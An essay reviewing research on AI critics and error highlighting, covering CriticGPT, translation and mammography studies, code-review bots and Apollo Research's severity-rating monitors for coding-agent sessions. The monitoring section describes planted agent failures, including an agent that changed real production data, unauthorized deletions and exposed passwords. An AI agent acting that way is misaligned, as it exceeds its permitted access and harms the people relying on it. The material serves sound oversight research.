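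Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial bugs than the critic's, but more than those of unaided contractors. They often deleted the critic's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own, so they probably tended to miss the bugs that the critic had missed.

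McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted incorrect criticisms.

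### A search that trades precision for coverage

Critiques with more comments were more likely to mention a particular bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets a user adjust the balance between catching bugs and inventing them without retraining the critic. It uses a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique.

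1. The program starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote some part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four critiques this way.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end-of-text marker from each and opens another quotation, which forces the critic to comment on something else. It samples four continuations of each critique, eight in all.
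4. The program again keeps the best two and continues until it has completed four rounds. By then it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, it chooses the critique with the highest value of *reward score + modifier × number of quoted passages*.

The user sets the modifier. The table shows its effect on three candidates with invented reward scores.

| Passages quoted | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
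|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With a modifier of 0, the program chooses the shortest critique, with 0.2 the middle one, and with 0.4 the longest, which the reward model scores lowest. McAleese and colleagues used four settings, at which CriticGPT quoted an average of two, three, four or five passages. They did not know which balance would be best for people who produce training data.

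Every candidate contains at least one quotation, so this critic never returns an empty list, but it can still miss a bug entirely. If it can't detect the bug in a program, it quotes something else, so the presence of a flag is no longer evidence that the program is wrong.

### Translators and highlighted errors

Translation offers the closest tests of bare error spans. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch in the main experiment. Each language had four groups of three translators. The first group saw no highlights, the second saw errors marked by xCOMET, and the third saw highlights on words the translation model had been uncertain about. The fourth saw "oracle" highlights on text that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

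None of the highlights made translators systematically faster. Two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical abstracts with highlights than in their own later work without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators spend time checking terminology when a medical term is marked, but can fix a marked style problem quickly.

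The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as negated statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without highlights. Overall quality differed little between the groups. The oracle highlights were only modestly better than the automatic ones, so more accurate highlights alone may not help translators much.

The translators' edits also show how they treated the unmarked text. The next table gives the percentage of characters changed by translators who saw the highlights, then by those who worked on the same text without them. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from the rates Sarti and colleagues report.

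| Language and highlights | Marked text, seen / not seen | Unmarked text, seen / not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37 / 18 | 8 / 3 |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25 / 11 | 11 / 4 |
| Italian, xCOMET | 28 / 14 | 14 / 4 |
| Dutch, oracle | 26 / 28 | 6 / 11 |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20 / 22 | 8 / 12 |
| Dutch, xCOMET | 24 / 28 | 7 / 12 |

The Dutch translators changed the highlighted text about as much whether or not they could see the highlights. But when they could see them, they changed only half to two-thirds as much of the remaining text, perhaps because the lack of highlighting reassured them. The Italian translators changed about three times as much of the remaining text when they could see the highlights. With three people in each group, personal habits could explain part of this difference, and many edits are matters of taste. Sarti and colleagues suspect cultural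 differences because the contrast was consistent across the translators in each language.

Despite the results for planted errors, most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some said that unhighlighted errors had led them to disregard the highlights and check every sentence. An obvious miss may therefore make reviewers more careful, but they then no longer use the critic as a guide.

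#### Pre-filled spans for evaluators

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, studied people who grade translations instead of correcting them. A critic based on GPT-4 marked errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and gave each segment a score.

Annotators who worked with the critic took 31 seconds per error span, compared with 71 for those who worked without it. Time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, so a supervisor who needs segments checked would save about 10% of the annotation time. The saving per span was larger mainly because the critic supplied most of the spans. Annotators who used it ended up with 1.63 spans per segment, compared with 0.45 for those who didn't.

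The experiment also directly tested whether annotators overlook errors that the critic misses. In 12 of every 100 segments, the researchers replaced part of the translation with nonsense and made sure the critic's marks did not cover it. Annotators with the critic marked 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for those without it, so on this measure the critic did not make people overlook the errors it had missed. However, annotators with the critic scored the damaged version below the original less often, in 76% of cases compared with 86% without it.

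Most of these misses are partial, because the critic usually marked something else in the damaged segments. A reader checking one marked phrase for an error is likely to notice nonsense nearby. The result is weaker evidence about subtle errors in texts with no marks.

The annotators also reacted to the misses by accepting fewer of the critic's suggestions. They accepted 84% in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after it.

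The critic marked nothing in about 24% of the segments, and annotators added no error to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the critic's recall is high, but the result would look the same if annotators had read unmarked segments less carefully. By the annotators' standards, then, the critic missed errors in at least 12% of the segments it left unmarked. Skipping these segments would save almost a quarter of the annotation budget and change only one comparison between translation systems. That makes skipping worthwhile for ranking systems, but a supervisor who has to find individual errors would miss all of those in the skipped segments.

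### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Radiologists faced the same problem decades before language models. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas of a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the computer's marks. Half of the cases were cancers, many of them chosen because the computer had missed them. After the readers did badly, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

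| Computer's output | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without any marks, which correspond to total misses. Excluding six cancers that were probably undetectable on the images, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the computer's output and 54% without it. This comparison rests on only five cancers, and the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers without marks did somewhat better even on cancers that the computer had marked correctly, so group differences may explain some of the gap, though probably not all.

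Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly. Readers may also have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the computer had not marked it, although the system's designers never meant the absence of a mark as a diagnosis. Relying on that absence may still have been reasonable. The system put about two marks on an average case, many of them false, so an unmarked image was informative. Readers who had the computer's output also recalled fewer healthy patients with unmarked images for further tests.

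The readers had learned how far to trust an unflagged image in an earlier trial, where the computer missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought that the proportion had stayed the same. The probability that an unflagged image contained a cancer had changed, and the readers had no way to see this. The earlier trial's average results had shown no significant effect of the computer on the readers, so such an effect can stay hidden when misses are a small part of the test.

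According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 study of computer-aided detection in practice, with 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, found no benefit from it and significantly lower sensitivity when it was used.

#### Silence or an explicit all-clear

A critic that finds no errors can either show nothing or report that it found none. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this difference on 152 students who looked for cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. The computer's verdict appeared as a message beside the image, with no mark on the image itself, and was wrong for a third of the images with cancer and a third of those without. Some students saw a message only when the computer suspected cancer. Others saw one with every image, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the computer did not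 suspect cancer.

Students missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was also larger. The best version showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. The softer message, "Cancer Likely", did not reduce misses overall. In one experiment students missed more cancers with that message than with none, and the researchers could not explain why. No group worked without the computer, so the experiments do not show how much harm an empty report does by itself.

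The result suggests caution about having a text critic display "No errors!" to a reader. Leaving the message out conveys the same information, but may make the reader less likely to stop looking for errors too early.

### Alarms that show likelihood

In experiments published in 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied alarms that show how likely a problem is. People did a tracking task while also watching a set of numbers for signs of a signal, and a simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to the mental load.

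Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, note that three-level alarms can reduce the performance problems of yes-or-no alarms, because the extra information guides people's responses. They compared three-level alarms with four-level ones. The fourth level may not help, since people may treat the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike, and so use the alarm as a yes-or-no one.

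The main problem with binary alarms is their threshold. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set it low to avoid misses. Most alarms are then false, and people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. With a graded alarm, the designer can keep the low threshold and still show which warnings are urgent.

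*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving study in which people who ignored an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Misses by a critic with few false alarms should affect people more, because they have good reason to trust its flags and may extend that trust to the passages it leaves unmarked.

Patterson and Kunar cite a 2017 study by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, which found that, on images, graded CAD information can be more effective than binary marks.

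### How far these results carry over to text

Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a mammogram reader is searching for a rare target, and can finish an image without looking closely at every part. A translator has to read every sentence, and errors are common. This may be why the annotators in Zouhar and colleagues' study found so many of the errors the critic missed. Someone who skims a long proof or a large code change for problems is more like the mammogram reader, especially if most of the work is correct.

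Participants in the alarm experiments had another task and used the alarm to decide when to look. A supervisor choosing which of a thousand outputs to open is in a similar position, so the evidence for graded alarms applies best to that choice. It is weaker evidence that shading each word by its risk would help someone who is already reading the text. None of the translation studies compared graded highlights with plain ones from the same detector, and the highlights in *QE4PE* had two severity levels in every version.

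Two precautions from mammography would be easy to try with text. In the laboratory, readers found the most cancers when they looked at an image before switching on the computer's marks. According to Patterson and Kunar, people also relied less on the computer after researchers described it as more fallible. A supervisor could read the output before the critic's report, or see the critic's measured miss rate next to that report.

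### Code review in use

OpenAI now runs a critic on every code change its engineers submit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. Because the new critic can search the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

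The developers accepted "modestly reduced recall" for the sake of precision, because engineers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If the reviewer makes only comments with a positive value, this amounts to a threshold on the probability that the comment is correct:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

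Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false one wastes another 10. If missing a bug would waste 60 minutes, a comment about it is worth making when its chance of being right exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. If missing the bug would waste 20 minutes, the threshold is 50%. A reviewer following this rule should therefore report a doubtful security hole but not an equally doubtful style problem.

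The formula gives an unreported doubt a value of zero, as if the engineer had no reviewer. If a clean review makes engineers read less carefully, leaving out a doubt is worse than having no reviewer, and the right threshold for reporting is lower. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Users can change the reporting threshold through written instructions, which range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. During training, OpenAI allows automatic checks of a model's code to be over-sensitive, since no engineer has to read their false alarms.

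By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer handled more than 100,000 external code changes a day. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, 46% of comments led to a code change. The reviewer commented on 36% of those agent-written changes, and the published figures do not show how many of the other 64% contained a bug.

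Whether an author changes the code after a comment is also an imperfect sign of whether the comment was right. The author may follow a harmless suggestion just to finish the review sooner, or leave a real but minor bug unfixed.

### Severity ratings instead of verdicts

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, published by the safety organization Apollo Research in July 2026, argues for graded output in a related task. Apollo's monitors read the full record of a coding agent's session and rate the worst problem of a given kind from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible). The paper gives three reasons for preferring such ratings to a verdict of safe or dangerous: they help users find the most serious cases in a large batch, let users rather than the monitor's developer choose the threshold, and provide a finer signal for training monitors.

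Apollo tested 16 models on 2,904 sessions into which another model had inserted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorized deletion. It compared each model's ratings with reference ratings, using Spearman correlation for order and average absolute difference for value. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation of any single model, at 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average difference, at 0.90 points.

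Models that rank sessions well can still need different thresholds. The table gives ratings for two of Apollo's examples. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed real data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Source of rating | Production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
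| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A supervisor who reviews everything rated 7 or higher would see both sessions if GPT-5.5 did the rating, and neither if any of the other three models did. At a threshold of 5, ratings from Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would separate the serious case from the trivial one. Being able to choose a threshold is therefore useful only if the supervisor has checked what that model's ratings mean.

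Averaging the ratings of different models helped more than running one model repeatedly, because repeated runs keep that model's consistent bias. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had an average difference of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.91. Models from the same company often erred on the same sessions. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among some Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

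"Calibration" here means agreement with a severity scale, not with the frequency of errors. A monitor that detects a possible catastrophe has to combine severity and likelihood into one number, but a supervisor weighing the consequences would want them separately.

The reference ratings came from a set of language models that knew which failure had been inserted. These ratings matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but Apollo Research cautions that the test rewards agreement with those models. Apollo's argument for severity ratings, based on what supervisors can do with them, is sound, but it has not yet published results for yes-or-no verdicts on the same sessions, so there is no measured comparison between the two.

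### Errors that nobody counts

Field reports can include counts of comments, reactions and code changes, but rarely of errors that neither the critic nor a person noticed. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a company's account of its own code-review bot, defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that code authors adopted, and recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. An error that nobody noticed leads to no suggestion, so it doesn't lower the bot's recall.

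Suppose a set of code changes contains 40 bugs. The bot reports 10, human reviewers report another 5, and the programmers fix all 15. The bot's recall by this definition is 10/15, or 67%, although it found only 25% of the bugs. Now suppose the human reviewers grow to rely on the bot and find only 2 bugs. This over-reliance should make the measure worse, but it raises the bot's recall to 10/12, or 83%, while the total number of bugs caught falls from 15 to 12.

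OpenHands also gives the bot perfect precision on any change where it makes no suggestion, whether or not the code has a bug, so withholding suggestions can raise the bot's average precision.

OpenAI's test of its reviewer has a similar limit. It measured recall on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed, so it leaves out any bug the earlier version missed. Trębacz and colleagues point out that judging new findings would also require further human review. They do mention that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, an outcome that could capture missed errors. But they give no numbers, and other improvements over the same period could have contributed.

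A supervisor can estimate the error rate among unflagged outputs by having people check a random sample without seeing what the critic reported. If they check 300 outputs and find no errors, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that they would have noticed an error. Planted errors can test whether they would, but may be easier to spot than natural ones. Both methods use review time on mostly correct outputs, which the critic was supposed to save.
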